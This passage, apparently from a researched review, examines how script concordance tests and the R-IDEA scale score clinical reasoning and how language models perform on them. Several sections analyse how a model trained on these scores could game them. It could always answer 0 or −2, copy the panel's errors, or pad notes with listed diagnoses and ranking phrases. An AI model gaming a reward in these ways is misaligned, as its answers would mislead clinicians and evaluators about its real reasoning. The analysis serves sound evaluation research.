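Another proposal is to merge the five answers into three: less likely, no change and more likely. In the invented test, this raises the score of the student who likes to sound definite from 47% to 100%. But always answering 0 still earns 67%, and random guessing earns 56% instead of 38%. Random guessing also earned more in the real tests, 44% to 54% on a three-point scale compared with 36% to 43% on five points, so Lubarsky and colleagues prefer to keep five. The geriatricians' test in *Pain Management in Older Adults* also still has five.

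Custers doubts that any such repair would last. If a school reuses the format, students will notice that 0 rarely scores well and start to avoid it, which also takes no clinical knowledge. Wan's tables partly support this. On six of the eight rebalanced papers, the highest-scoring fixed answer was −2. On the third-year paper in 2013, always answering −2 would have scored 47% and always answering 0 would have scored 14%, while the weakest tenth of real students averaged 50%. Rebalancing did lower the best score a fixed answer could get, from 46% and 51% on the two 2012 papers to between 35% and 47% afterwards. But much of the drop in the score for always answering 0 came from shifting credit to a different answer.

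Wan and colleagues also suggest telling students that extreme and middle answers are roughly balanced, to discourage them from playing safe. This is honest, but it also gives a student who knows only that a finding points towards a disease a reason to choose +2 over +1, whatever the finding.

### Predicting the panel and reporting a probability

These repairs change which answers score well, but the scoring rule still rewards agreement with the panel. An answer's credit is its number of votes divided by the votes for the most common answer, so the most common answer always earns full credit. A candidate who knew how the panel had voted would therefore always give that answer. The formula includes neither the patient's disease nor the candidate's own estimate of its probability.

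For the patient with nausea from the previous section, a candidate might work out that nausea lowers the probability of positional vertigo from 50% to 40%, which calls for −1. The candidate also suspects that most doctors will see nausea as typical of positional vertigo, and expects seven panellists to choose +1, two to choose 0 and one to choose −1. If the panel answers as expected, the candidate scores 1 ÷ 7, or 0.14, for giving the calculated answer of −1, and 1 for giving the panel's most common answer of +1.

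Candidates who are unsure how the panel voted do best with the answer that has the highest average credit across the possible votes, even if they are certain that answer is wrong. Suppose a candidate knows that a finding matters but not in which direction, and thinks the panel's votes for the answers −2 to +2 are equally likely to be (0, 0, 4, 5, 1) or (1, 5, 4, 0, 0). Choosing +1 or −1 earns 1 in one case and nothing in the other, an average of 0.5. Choosing 0, which means that the finding makes no difference, earns 0.8 in both cases, even though the candidate knows it is wrong.

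Forecasters have a different kind of rule for getting people to say what they think. A scoring rule is proper if people maximise their expected score by reporting their real probability, and strictly proper if nothing else does as well. The best known is the quadratic or Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. In one version, a candidate states a probability *q* that the patient has the disease, and the score is

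1 − (1 − *q*)² if the patient has it, and 1 − *q*² if not.

If the candidate really believes the probability is *p*, the expected score is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*²) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on what the candidate reports, and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*, whatever other doctors would say. A candidate whose belief is 40% has an expected score of 0.76 if they report 40%, 0.75 if they report 50%, and 0.51 if they report 90% to sound decisive.

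Candidates can still earn credit despite ignorance under a proper rule. If 40% of the patients in an examination have the disease, a candidate who writes 40% every time also averages 0.76, so examiners would have to look at how far candidates exceed that figure. Chance-corrected measures of agreement make a similar adjustment. But that candidate is honestly reporting that they know only how common the disease is, whereas someone who chooses 0 out of ignorance on a script concordance test is claiming that the finding is irrelevant.

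The larger difficulty is that examiners can use a proper scoring rule for diagnoses only if they know who had the disease. Custers remarks that data, not reasoning, settle likelihoods, and examiners deliberately write script concordance questions about situations that experts have not settled. They could use past patients whose diagnosis later became clear, but they would need many patients, because a reckless forecast can score higher than a careful one on a single patient. If the patient turns out to have the disease, a forecast of 90% scores 0.99 and one of 40% scores 0.64. For questions about treatment, there may be no outcome that shows which choice was right. Examiners could still ask candidates to forecast how the panel will split and score the forecasts with a proper rule, but this would only measure more exactly how well candidates know the panel.

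### A learner trained on the score

None of these researchers trained a model on a script concordance score, so the effects of doing so can only be inferred. On the invented test, a model that answers at random earns 38%. If it learned the direction of every finding but still gave only extreme answers, it would earn 47%. If it learned to always answer 0, which requires no medical knowledge, it would earn 73%. The model would therefore probably drift towards the middle of the scale well before it learned to interpret the findings. On a rebalanced test like the third-year paper of 2013, it would drift towards −2 instead.

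A model that kept learning could do better than always answering 0, because the panel's most common answer earns 1 on the first two questions, where 0 earns 0.6. But some training methods might make those better answers hard to learn. Under Group Relative Policy Optimization, once the model answers 0 every time, all its attempts at a question earn the same credit, so comparing them with their average provides no signal for changing its answers. Before training, a developer could measure how much reward the best fixed answer earns.

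A model that did escape would learn to predict the panel. This would look like clinical knowledge where the panel was right, but where it was wrong, as in the guide's example of vertigo attacks that last 30 minutes, training would teach the model the panel's mistake and penalise it for answering correctly. Under the quadratic score, a model with no clinical knowledge would instead settle on the disease's prevalence as its estimate. From there, any step towards the true probability would raise its expected score, even if the panel had voted the other way.

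## Script concordance items given to language models

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Liam McCoy and colleagues tested ten language models on script concordance questions. They used 750 questions from ten collections in several countries and specialties, each with a key from a panel of experts, and compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully trained doctors). PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of the paper, lists five of the scores.

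| Model | Developer | Trained to reason before answering | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | Yes | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | No | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | Yes | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | Yes | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Google | Yes | 52.1% |

The models did much worse on script concordance tests than they usually do on medical multiple-choice questions. Those trained to reason matched or beat the students on several of the tests, but not the senior residents or attending physicians. A score of 67.8% is better than it sounds, because the specialists who set the key for Wan's Australian test averaged only 79.4%.

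Training a model to reason doesn't always make it worse at this task, since o3, a reasoning model, had the highest score of all. The preprint from McCoy's group, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, had tested only four models, and its results seemed to show that such training was harmful. GPT-4o came first with 63.6%, while the reasoning model o1-preview scored 58.5%, despite usually doing better on other medical tests. PcMED Project still draws a version of that lesson from the final paper, suggesting that such training may make models less flexible under uncertainty.

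### Overconfidence or response style

McCoy and colleagues attribute the low scores to "striking overconfidence". In their analysis, models chose −2 and +2 too often and failed to recognise findings that should not have changed their view.

Aggregate scoring penalises extreme answers even when they point the right way, which is a problem for the first part of this reading. On Lineberry's kidney test, moving extreme answers one step toward the middle raised the average score by almost 20 points, more than the gap of under 16 points between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. The effect on McCoy's questions could be large or small, depending on how often their panels chose the extremes.

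A low score can mean either that a model got the direction wrong or that it got the direction right but overstated it. On Question 1 of the invented test in the previous section, five of the ten panellists chose +1, and one each chose −1 and +2. A model therefore earns 0.20 for answering −1, the wrong direction, and also for answering +2, an overstatement.

A model may choose +2 because it overstates how much the new information matters, which can be a real clinical fault, or because it applies "much more likely" more loosely than the panel did. Counting extreme answers does not distinguish between these causes.

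Researchers could separate the two by rescoring the models' and doctors' answers after changing each −2 to −1 and each +2 to +1. In the example, the first model's credit would rise to 1 and the second's would stay at 0.20. If the models gained much more than the attending physicians did, response style would account for that part of the gap. Researchers could also ask each model for the probability of the diagnosis before and after the finding. A model that moves from 30% to 45% and then reports +2 is using the scale's most extreme rating for a modest change in probability.

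Rescoring wouldn't help a model that reacts to irrelevant findings, since +1 is still wrong where the answer is 0. For this problem, it is more useful to compare how often the model gives a non-zero answer on questions where most of the panel chose 0 and on the rest. If the rate is 90% on both, the model can't distinguish relevant findings from irrelevant ones. If it is 50% on the first group and 95% on the second, the model distinguishes them fairly well but has a lower threshold than the panel for treating a finding as relevant.

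No one seems to have published either analysis for language models. McCoy's group examined response patterns, which can show that models favour the ends of the scale but not how many points they lose by doing so.

Some evidence suggests that response style doesn't explain the whole gap. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* tested newer models, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on an examination in prenatal diagnosis. Those two got every matching question right. On questions that required combining a patient's history and test results, even the best model was up to 25 percentage points less accurate than a chief physician. The examination had no likelihood scale, so a habit of choosing +2 can't explain this difference, though the comparison is with only one senior doctor in one field.

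### Emergency cases, one finding at a time

Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *ER-Reason*, built a similar test from the records of real emergency patients at a large academic hospital. In the 2026 version, an emergency physician wrote 194 cases from the notes, each with three to five possible diagnoses. The model receives one new finding at a time, rates how it changes the likelihood of one diagnosis on the scale from −2 to +2, and then ranks all the diagnoses again. The cases contain 787 such steps.

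This format addresses one of Custers's objections to the original test, because a model has to keep considering the rival diagnoses. However, the answer key relied on only three physicians, rather than the recommended 15 to 20 panellists. Two answered independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two gave exactly the same answer only 52.6% of the time, so nearly half of the key depended on the third physician's decision. A model that agreed with the overruled physician got no credit.

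Mehandru and colleagues score the updates with a weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ ÷ Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ, where *w*ᵢⱼ = |*i* − *j*| ÷ 4

*O*ᵢⱼ is the number of questions on which the physicians answered *i* and the model answered *j*. *E*ᵢⱼ is the number expected if the model's answers were shuffled at random among the questions. The weight *w* is 0 for an exact match, 0.25 for a difference of one step, and 1 when the model answered −2 and the physicians answered +2. The reported kappa is the average of the values calculated at each stage of the cases.

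A model that always gives the same answer scores exactly zero. Shuffling identical answers changes nothing, so the observed and expected disagreement are equal. In symbols, suppose the physicians answered *i* on *n*ᵢ of *N* questions and the model always answered 0. Then *O*ᵢ₀ = *n*ᵢ, and *E*ᵢ₀ = *n*ᵢ × *N* ÷ *N*, which is also *n*ᵢ. The ratio is 1 and kappa is 0, whichever fixed answer the model picks. (If the physicians also gave one answer throughout, the formula divides zero by zero and kappa has no value.)

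Kappa removes the reward for always choosing the midpoint but not the penalty for overstatement. Suppose the physicians answer −1 to four questions, 0 to two and +1 to four.

| Model's answers | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 every time | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| −2, 0 and +2, always in the right direction | 2.0 | 4.4 | 0.55 |
| −1, 0 and +1, with one −1 and one +1 reversed | 1.0 | 2.4 | 0.58 |
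| The same as the physicians' | 0 | 2.4 | 1 |

The model in the third row rates one finding as evidence for a disease when it is evidence against, and makes the opposite mistake on another. It still scores slightly higher than the model in the second row, which gets the direction of every finding right but overstates their strength.

### What the emergency cases show about reasoning

Mehandru and colleagues tested eight models. GPT-5.2 scored 0.677 in its ordinary mode and 0.676 when it reasoned at length before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.662 without extended reasoning and 0.652 with it, and extended reasoning also came with significantly worse rankings of the diagnoses. However, o4-mini, a reasoning model, had the best score, 0.691. The researchers did not vary how long the models could reason, so more time might have helped.

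The 0.68 is hard to judge because the paper reports no kappa for the physicians. It does report the rank correlation between two physicians' final rankings of the diagnoses, which was 0.766, where 1 means identical orders. The best model reached 0.634 against the physicians' consensus. That is a real gap, and overstatement probably could not cause it directly, since a ranking contains no extreme answers.

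Showing the models a physician's one-sentence rationale for each finding raised GPT-5.2's kappa from 0.677 to 0.795, and every other model improved too. Mehandru and colleagues suggest that models may know the medicine but struggle to organise it and revise their beliefs. However, the rationales also revealed much of the answer. In one sample rationale, the physician wrote that abdominal tenderness is not typical of a clot in the lung, "making it the least likely diagnosis", so a model given this rationale doesn't have to work out whether the finding makes a clot more or less likely. Mehandru and colleagues acknowledge that the rationales may have helped partly by pointing to the relevant diagnosis.

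Another result from the same study fits poorly with the idea that step-by-step revision is the main difficulty. When each model received all the evidence at once and had to give only the diagnosis, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning got 61.9% right, compared with 70.1% when it received the same evidence in stages. Six of the other seven models also did better in stages. The staged version required a one-sentence justification for each update, while the all-at-once prompt forbade any explanation. The comparison therefore mixes the order of the evidence with the chance to write something down, but receiving evidence gradually still can't have been much of a handicap.

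In one case that the paper prints in full, GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning reached the correct diagnosis after four findings but updated its beliefs wrongly along the way. As with the Dutch patient without an ECG, an outcome reward would give full marks. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. "Wrongly" here means differently from the physicians, who often differed from each other, so developers shouldn't treat every mismatch as a fault to train away.

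The closest thing to an analysis of response style is Mehandru and colleagues' count of how often each model gave a non-zero update. Across the 787 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 737 non-zero updates with extended reasoning and 418 without it. For GPT-5.2 the difference was small and in the opposite direction, with 323 with extended reasoning and 354 without it. Kappa barely changed in either case, so models with similar scores can differ widely in how often they update. The count doesn't separate +1 from +2, and there is no matching count for the physicians, so it can't show whether Claude updated too much or GPT-5.2 too little.

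### Why reasoning models did better elsewhere

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) reported a clear advantage for reasoning models. They tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, with questions about possible diagnoses, tests, the final diagnosis, treatment and other matters. Each question had a fixed answer key, and the models could select several options.

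They combined accuracy on the five types of question into a score called PrIME-LLM. Each accuracy becomes a point on one of five spokes of a wheel, and the score is the area inside the points divided by the area for a perfect model. Since each slice of the area depends on the product of two neighbouring accuracies, the formula works out as

PrIME-LLM = (*r*₁*r*₂ + *r*₂*r*₃ + *r*₃*r*₄ + *r*₄*r*₅ + *r*₅*r*₁) ÷ 5

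The eleven models optimised for reasoning averaged 0.76, and the other ten averaged 0.67. A model with the same accuracy on every spoke scores the square of that accuracy, so these averages correspond to accuracies of roughly 87% and 82%. The reasoning models' advantage in ordinary accuracy is therefore about five percentage points, or four in Rao and colleagues' own regression. The formula is also slightly arbitrary, because the score depends on the order of the spokes. Accuracies of 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.65 if the two weak spokes are neighbours and 0.60 if a strong one separates them.

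Mehandru and colleagues suspect that reasoning models do better on tidy textbook problems but lose that advantage on real patients. They may be right, but the two studies also made different comparisons. ER-Reason compared the same model with extended reasoning on and off. Rao and colleagues compared different models and left the reasoning setting off where one existed. Their reasoning group included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, while the other group included the much older Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Opus. The reasoning group's advantage could therefore come from newer training data or better training in general. The cases are on a public website, so they may also be more likely to appear in the newer models' training data.

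The two studies agree more closely about the early part of a case. Rao and colleagues found that models failed most often when listing possible diagnoses, in many cases more than 80% of the time. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a summary from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, adds that all the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given the full information. But a list failed if it left out one correct diagnosis or included one wrong one. Under that rule, one doctor's list would often fail if graded against another's for the same patient. The models also received the information for each new stage regardless of how they had done on the last, so a high final score doesn't show that they could have reached the diagnosis on their own.

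### Updates checked against what happened

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, used patient outcomes rather than a panel or an answer key, either of which can be wrong about a patient. They took records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later went on a ventilator, and asked models at several points in the first day for the probability that the patient would need one within 24 hours. The model saw only the patient's data in one condition, and in the other it also saw its own previous assessment, which it could keep or revise.

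Seeing the earlier assessment made the main model, Qwen3-8B, less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. Its average error rose by 3.6 percentage points. Average error also rose in all seven other models, by as little as 0.4 points in one.

To find out why, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's data fixed and changed only the earlier probability estimate attributed to the model. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points. The earlier figure was invented, so a careful forecaster should have largely ignored it. Telling the model that its previous assessment might be wrong made it follow that assessment a little less, but its errors became slightly larger.

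They also altered the new measurements. Much worse breathing raised the estimate by 45 points, and an equally large improvement lowered it by 26. Some of that difference arises because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall, but part of it remained after they allowed for this. When they told the model that there were no new measurements, its estimate didn't change. This doesn't necessarily contradict McCoy's finding that models react to irrelevant information, because the test was much easier. A statement that nothing has changed gives the model no reason to revise its estimate, while a recent skin lesion in a patient with vertigo might seem to.

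These models were small, and Qwen3-8B could barely do the task. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, was 0.281 without the earlier assessment and 0.284 with it. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25 regardless of which patients were ventilated. Seeing the earlier assessment also raised the model's estimates by 9.5 points on average. If 31% of the later assessments came within 24 hours of ventilation, raising every estimate by 9.5 points would alone increase the average absolute error by about 3.6 points. Much of the harm may therefore come from a general increase in the model's estimates rather than a failure to weigh particular findings.

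Zeng and Zhang switched off the models' visible reasoning, so their results don't show whether reasoning helps. In ER-Reason, extended reasoning made little difference to two models' agreement with emergency physicians, but nobody has run the same comparison against outcomes with a strong model, so the question remains open. GPT-5.2 appears to be the newest model with published results on script-concordance-style questions, and it is now a year old. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do, though the flaws in the scoring rules don't depend on the model.

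### Panels made of language models

Outcomes are often unavailable and expert panels are expensive, so some researchers have tried to replace the panel with models. Hudon, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, had GPT-4o write a 32-question script concordance test on heart and lung disease. Charlin, who introduced the format, was one of the researchers. Six AI "experts" set the key. These were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Microsoft 365 Copilot, each used once with the students' course notes and once without.

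Twenty-five second-year students averaged 22.8 out of 32, and internal consistency was 0.76. The systems that had seen the notes agreed with the students more closely than those that hadn't, with average correlations of 0.64 and 0.41. Hudon and colleagues conclude that such systems can "reliably simulate expert clinical reasoning". But agreement with second-year students who had studied the same notes is weak evidence of expertise. They acknowledge as a limitation that the study had no human panel for comparison.

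Every student got full marks on four of the 32 questions. These four ask how useful a chest X-ray or the patient's history is for telling diseases apart, and give no new finding to interpret. Students averaged only 0.15 on another question, which asks how a normal oxygen level of 97% affects the hypothesis of pneumonia severe enough to need hospital care. Either most of the students misjudged a simple finding or the AI panel did, and the study cannot show which.

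A panel of models may also hide disagreement. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* reports a Delphi study, in which experts rate statements over several rounds to see where opinion settles. The 24 human experts in pathology reached agreement on 141 of 180 questions. When the researchers put the questions to each model five times at each setting, its answers agreed with each other more often than the experts' had. Llama 3, at the setting that allows the least randomness, agreed with itself on all 180, including the 39 on which the experts had not reached agreement. This is unsurprising because repeated answers from one model aren't independent opinions, but a scoring key built from them would present contested questions as settled.

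Models on a panel also have their own response style. In *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, İyigün, Dünki and colleagues found that models ranked proposed reporting standards in roughly the same order as an international group of experts, but tended to endorse everything. The strength of this tendency depended partly on how the researchers asked.

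These faults may be tolerable in a classroom exercise with a teacher present, but using such a panel as a training reward would be circular. Suppose a developer used Hudon's six panellists to train one of the three systems on the panel, and each system gave the same answer with and without the notes. If the three systems chose −2, 0 and +2, each answer would have two of the six votes. Aggregate scoring would give all three answers full credit, so the model would be rewarded for repeating its existing answer. If all three systems made the same mistake, training would penalise the model for correcting it.

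Using a different company's models as the panel would remove the direct circularity, but the models would still share errors because they learned from similar text. Human experts share errors too, as the vertigo example in the guide suggests, but they have at least seen what happened to some of their patients.

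## Rating written reasoning: the R-IDEA scale, from doctors' notes to model output

R-IDEA is a 10-point scale for rating the clinical reasoning in a doctor's note. Raters can apply it to the assessments doctors already write for every patient they admit to hospital, so doctors don't have to sit a special examination. Language models write the same kind of prose, so researchers have used the scale on their output too.

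R-IDEA revises IDEA, an earlier tool by Elizabeth Baker and colleagues. The name stands for the four parts of a note that it rates: the interpretive summary of the case, the differential diagnosis (the list of diseases that could explain it), the explanation of the leading diagnosis, and the alternatives. IDEA gave raters little guidance on what a note had to contain for each score, and they agreed only moderately. In *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) quote an intraclass correlation of 0.64 for IDEA's diagnostic reasoning scores, where values near 0 mean no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

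Schaye, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, made the scale more reliable by giving raters specific things to count. Two invented notes about the same patient show how it works. The first reads:

"Shortness of breath, probably heart failure. Start furosemide."

The second reads:

"A 72-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a previous heart attack has had three days of worsening shortness of breath and has signs of volume overload. Heart failure is most likely, because her neck veins are raised and her BNP is high. Pneumonia is less likely, because she has no fever and her white cell count is normal. Start furosemide."

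Furosemide makes the body shed fluid, and BNP is a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain.

| Part | What earns points | First note | Second note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary (0–4) | One point each for risk factors, the main complaint, its time course, and a medical term that sums up the findings, such as "volume overload" | 1 | 4 |
| Differential diagnosis (0–2) | 1 if the list or its order is vague or only implied; 2 if the note names more than one diagnosis and states which is most likely | 0 | 2 |
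| Explanation of the leading diagnosis (0–2) | One point for each objective fact in its support, up to two | 0 | 2 |
| Alternatives explained (0–2) | The same, for at least one alternative | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 1 | 10 |

Both notes give the same diagnosis and treatment. The first doctor may have looked at the neck veins, checked for fever and ruled out pneumonia without writing any of it down. The second note is still better, because a colleague who takes over at night can see what the second doctor considered and why. But the nine extra points are for what was written down, and the two doctors may have reasoned in the same way.

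### The validation study

Schaye and colleagues tested the scale on 252 admission notes by 30 residents and fellows (more senior trainees) at a New York medical centre. Three of the physicians who developed the scale rated the same 50 notes, and their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.84. Raters from outside the group might agree less, although other faculty found the scale easy to use after a 15-minute introduction.

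The average note scored 5.75. The developers counted 6 or more as high quality, and 53% of the notes qualified. They chose that cut-off with the Hofstee method, which combined four physicians' opinions about what scores and failure rates were acceptable. So the 53% partly reflects how many low-quality notes those physicians were prepared to accept.

Most notes summarized the patient well but gave weak arguments for the diagnosis. The average score was 3.37 out of 4 for the summary and only 0.49 out of 2 for explaining alternatives. A note with full marks for its summary needs two more points to reach 6, the threshold for high quality, so it can qualify without giving any reason for or against an alternative.

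The raters saw only the assessment and plan, so they judged whether a note showed reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate. If the laboratory had in fact reported a high white cell count for the woman with heart failure, the second note would still have scored 10. Schaye and colleagues expected supervisors using the scale in practice to check accuracy too. The study also had too few trainees to test whether R-IDEA scores were related to any other measure of ability. Its evidence therefore supports using the scale for feedback on notes much better than it supports ranking people or models by how well they reason.

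### Models at the top of the scale

In *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians*, Cabral, Restrepo and colleagues (2024) used the R-IDEA scale to compare GPT-4 with 21 attending physicians and 18 residents on simulated cases. Physician's Weekly (2024) reported median scores of 10 for GPT-4, 9 for the attending physicians and 8 for the residents.

In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) then gave the same 20 cases to OpenAI's o1-preview. Each case had four stages, from the patient's arrival to the test results, so the model wrote 80 responses. It earned a perfect score on 78 of them. GPT-4 had earned 47 perfect scores, attending physicians 28 and residents 16. *Science* published the study in 2026 with "superhuman" removed from the title.

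Counting only perfect scores makes the gap look larger than it is. A response that leaves out how long the patient has been ill scores 9 and counts as a failure, just like one that scores 2. GPT-4 led the attending physicians 47 to 28 in perfect scores, but their median scores differed by one point.

In Medical Xpress' *Chatbot outperforms physicians in clinical reasoning* (2024), Adam Rodman, who worked on both studies, took the GPT-4 result as a sign of "real reasoning—maybe better reasoning than people". *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* similarly describes R-IDEA as a way to evaluate "the quality of the reasoning process". Jiang and colleagues hold instead that the scale measures how well someone has written down their reasoning, and that the models may simply write more fully than doctors.

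Several results favour the second view. GPT-4 had more instances of incorrect reasoning than the doctors it outscored, according to MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test*. The hospital's press release, which Lab Manager republished, said the bot was "just plain wrong" significantly more often. A scale that measured the quality of reasoning should not have ranked GPT-4 first on those responses.

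The prompt for o1-preview also asked for a summary of the problem, a prioritised differential diagnosis and a justification, the parts that R-IDEA scores. The circumstances in which doctors write seem to affect their scores a great deal. Residents had a median of 8 on the simulated cases, while the residents and fellows in New York averaged 5.75 on real notes. The comparison is rough because the hospitals, patients and raters all differed, but the difference is about as large as the gap between GPT-4 and the residents.

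Brodeur and colleagues also checked how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses, those that could be disastrous to overlook, each response included at the first stage of the case. o1-preview included a median of 92% of them, not significantly more than GPT-4 or either group of doctors. With only 18 usable cases, a real advantage could easily have gone undetected. Still, the near-perfect R-IDEA scores did not come with a clear improvement in the part of the answer most important to patient safety.

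The models do have diagnostic ability. In another of Brodeur and colleagues' experiments, o1 and two attending physicians suggested diagnoses for 79 real emergency patients, and raters judged the suggestions without knowing who had made them. With only the information from triage, o1 named the right diagnosis or a very close one for 65.8% of patients, compared with 54.4% and 48.1% for the two doctors. By admission, when more was known, the better of the two doctors was within four percentage points of o1. The experiment scored the diagnoses, so it can't show whether the written reasoning behind them was good.

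### Credit for long lists

An electronic letter to *Science*, reproduced in allenlimd's post *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, attributes part of the models' lead to scoring rules that reward long answers. Its main criticism concerns a set of patient-management cases on which, in the published version, o1-preview scored 89% and doctors with conventional resources scored 34%. One question, about a patient with unintentional weight loss, offers 19 points across 22 items. Ordering an abdominal CT scan and asking whether the patient can afford food each earn one point, and there is no deduction for unnecessary or wrong tests.

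For another patient, who turned out to have Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. The raters scored the plan 1 out of 2, or "helpful". Like the novice who selected nearly everything on a patient management problem, the model got credit for the useful items in a long list.

This criticism applies less to R-IDEA, which gives no more points after two facts about an alternative diagnosis. A response with ten alternatives can't score higher than one with a single well-explained alternative, although it doesn't score lower either. The scale mainly rewards including every required part, which a fairly short note can do.

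allenlimd also argues that the models' advantage is small or absent wherever a score measures focused judgement, and gives a set of six diagnostic cases as one example. But o1-preview scored about 20 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources on those cases. The margin of error ran from just below zero to 41 points, so the result is compatible with a large advantage as well as with none.

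An earlier trial using the same six cases offers better evidence about list length, because it limited everyone's answers. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, asked for three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and at most three next steps. Raters marked each part for correctness without knowing who had written it. The median score was 92% for GPT-4 alone and 74% for doctors with conventional resources. Long lists of diagnoses or tests can't explain that gap. Fuller writing might still explain some of it, since nothing limited how many findings went into each box, and the doctors had one hour for up to six cases.

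The published paper already acknowledged part of the criticism. The letter quotes a warning in the paper's discussion that existing benchmarks may overstate how well AI models would do with messy clinical data. It also notes that the paper describes the gains on cannot-miss diagnoses and on these six cases as not robust.

Another solution is to penalize padding. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. If the answer key lists four alternative diagnoses, only the model's four best matches count. The model loses a point for each diagnosis beyond ten, or beyond twice the number in the key if that is larger. The rule deters very long lists, but a model can still name ten diagnoses to fill four places without penalty.

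### A scale with no room left

Because o1-preview earned perfect R-IDEA scores on 78 of 80 responses, the scale can hardly show that a later model is better, even if that model is much better at medicine. A model with 80 perfect scores would differ from o1-preview on only two responses, and if the two models were equally good, both differences would favour the same model half the time.

A developer who used the scale as a training reward would have the same problem. Suppose they use Group Relative Policy Optimization with groups of eight attempts. If a model scores 10 on 97.5% of its attempts, and attempts are independent, all eight will score 10 in about 82% of groups (0.975⁸), and the model will learn nothing from those groups.

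In most of the remaining groups, one attempt scores below 10. If it scores 9 and the other seven score 10, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the 9 a weight of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. The attempt that scored 9 might be the only one with the right diagnosis, and might have lost its point for not mentioning when the illness began. Training would still push the model away from that attempt and towards the other seven.

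Harder cases leave more room below the scale's maximum. In *Clinical Reasoning and Knowledge Assessment of Rheumatology Residents Compared to AI Models*, the median R-IDEA score was 7.0 for residents, 7.5 for ordinary GPT-4 and 8.5 for a version with additional training. A developer could also raise the maximum, for example by counting five supporting facts instead of two, but that would reward models for writing more.

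### Scoring notes by computer

Supervisors rarely have time to rate trainees' notes, so Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the work in *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*. They trained models on human ratings of 700 notes from New York University and 450 from the University of Cincinnati, then tested the models on 155 and 92 later notes, respectively. They left out the interpretive summary, which they judged too complex for the technology, and merged the two explanation scores into one.

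They measured accuracy mainly with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen note that deserves a given score above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the model had to recognise | New York | Cincinnati |
|---|---|---|
| No differential diagnosis (score 0) | 0.87 | Different method |
| Explicit, prioritised differential (score 2) | 0.89 | Different method |
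| Well-explained reasoning (score 2) | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The models were poor at recognising notes that deserved the middle score of 1. For the differential, the New York model for this score reached only 0.57 during development. The researchers therefore gave a 1 to any note that the models for 0 and 2 had not identified as theirs.

In Cincinnati, a simpler program scored the differential best. It searched the note for disease names and for phrases that rank them, such as "most likely". A note with two diagnoses and such a phrase got full marks. The program agreed with the human raters reasonably well, with F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.80 for the three levels. F1 combines the share of the program's classifications that are right with the share of relevant notes it finds, and 1 is perfect.

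But a resident could satisfy this program by writing "heart failure most likely, pneumonia less likely" in every note, whatever was wrong with the patient. Schaye and colleagues intend the scores only for feedback, where mistakes do little harm and residents have no obvious reason to cheat. However, the planned dashboards will show each resident's percentage of high-quality notes next to a target. Residents who want to reach the target may learn to write the phrases before they learn to weigh the diagnoses.

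### Good marks for incomplete investigations

Newer language models can apply the whole scale, including the summary. Braitsch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 rate 1,008 thinking traces (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) from 17 of the 32 models they tested. The average score was 8.22, and 91% of the traces reached the cut-off of 6, but mean accuracy across all 32 models was only 56%.

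Those two percentages are less contradictory than they look, because the cut-off of 6 came from trainees' notes in New York, while the accuracy score required precise diagnoses and treatments for some of the hardest cases in the specialty. The abstract describes reasoning scores as having "decorrelated from accuracy", but the results show a moderate correlation of 0.56 between the models' average reasoning scores and their accuracy, which accounts for about 31% of the variation between models.

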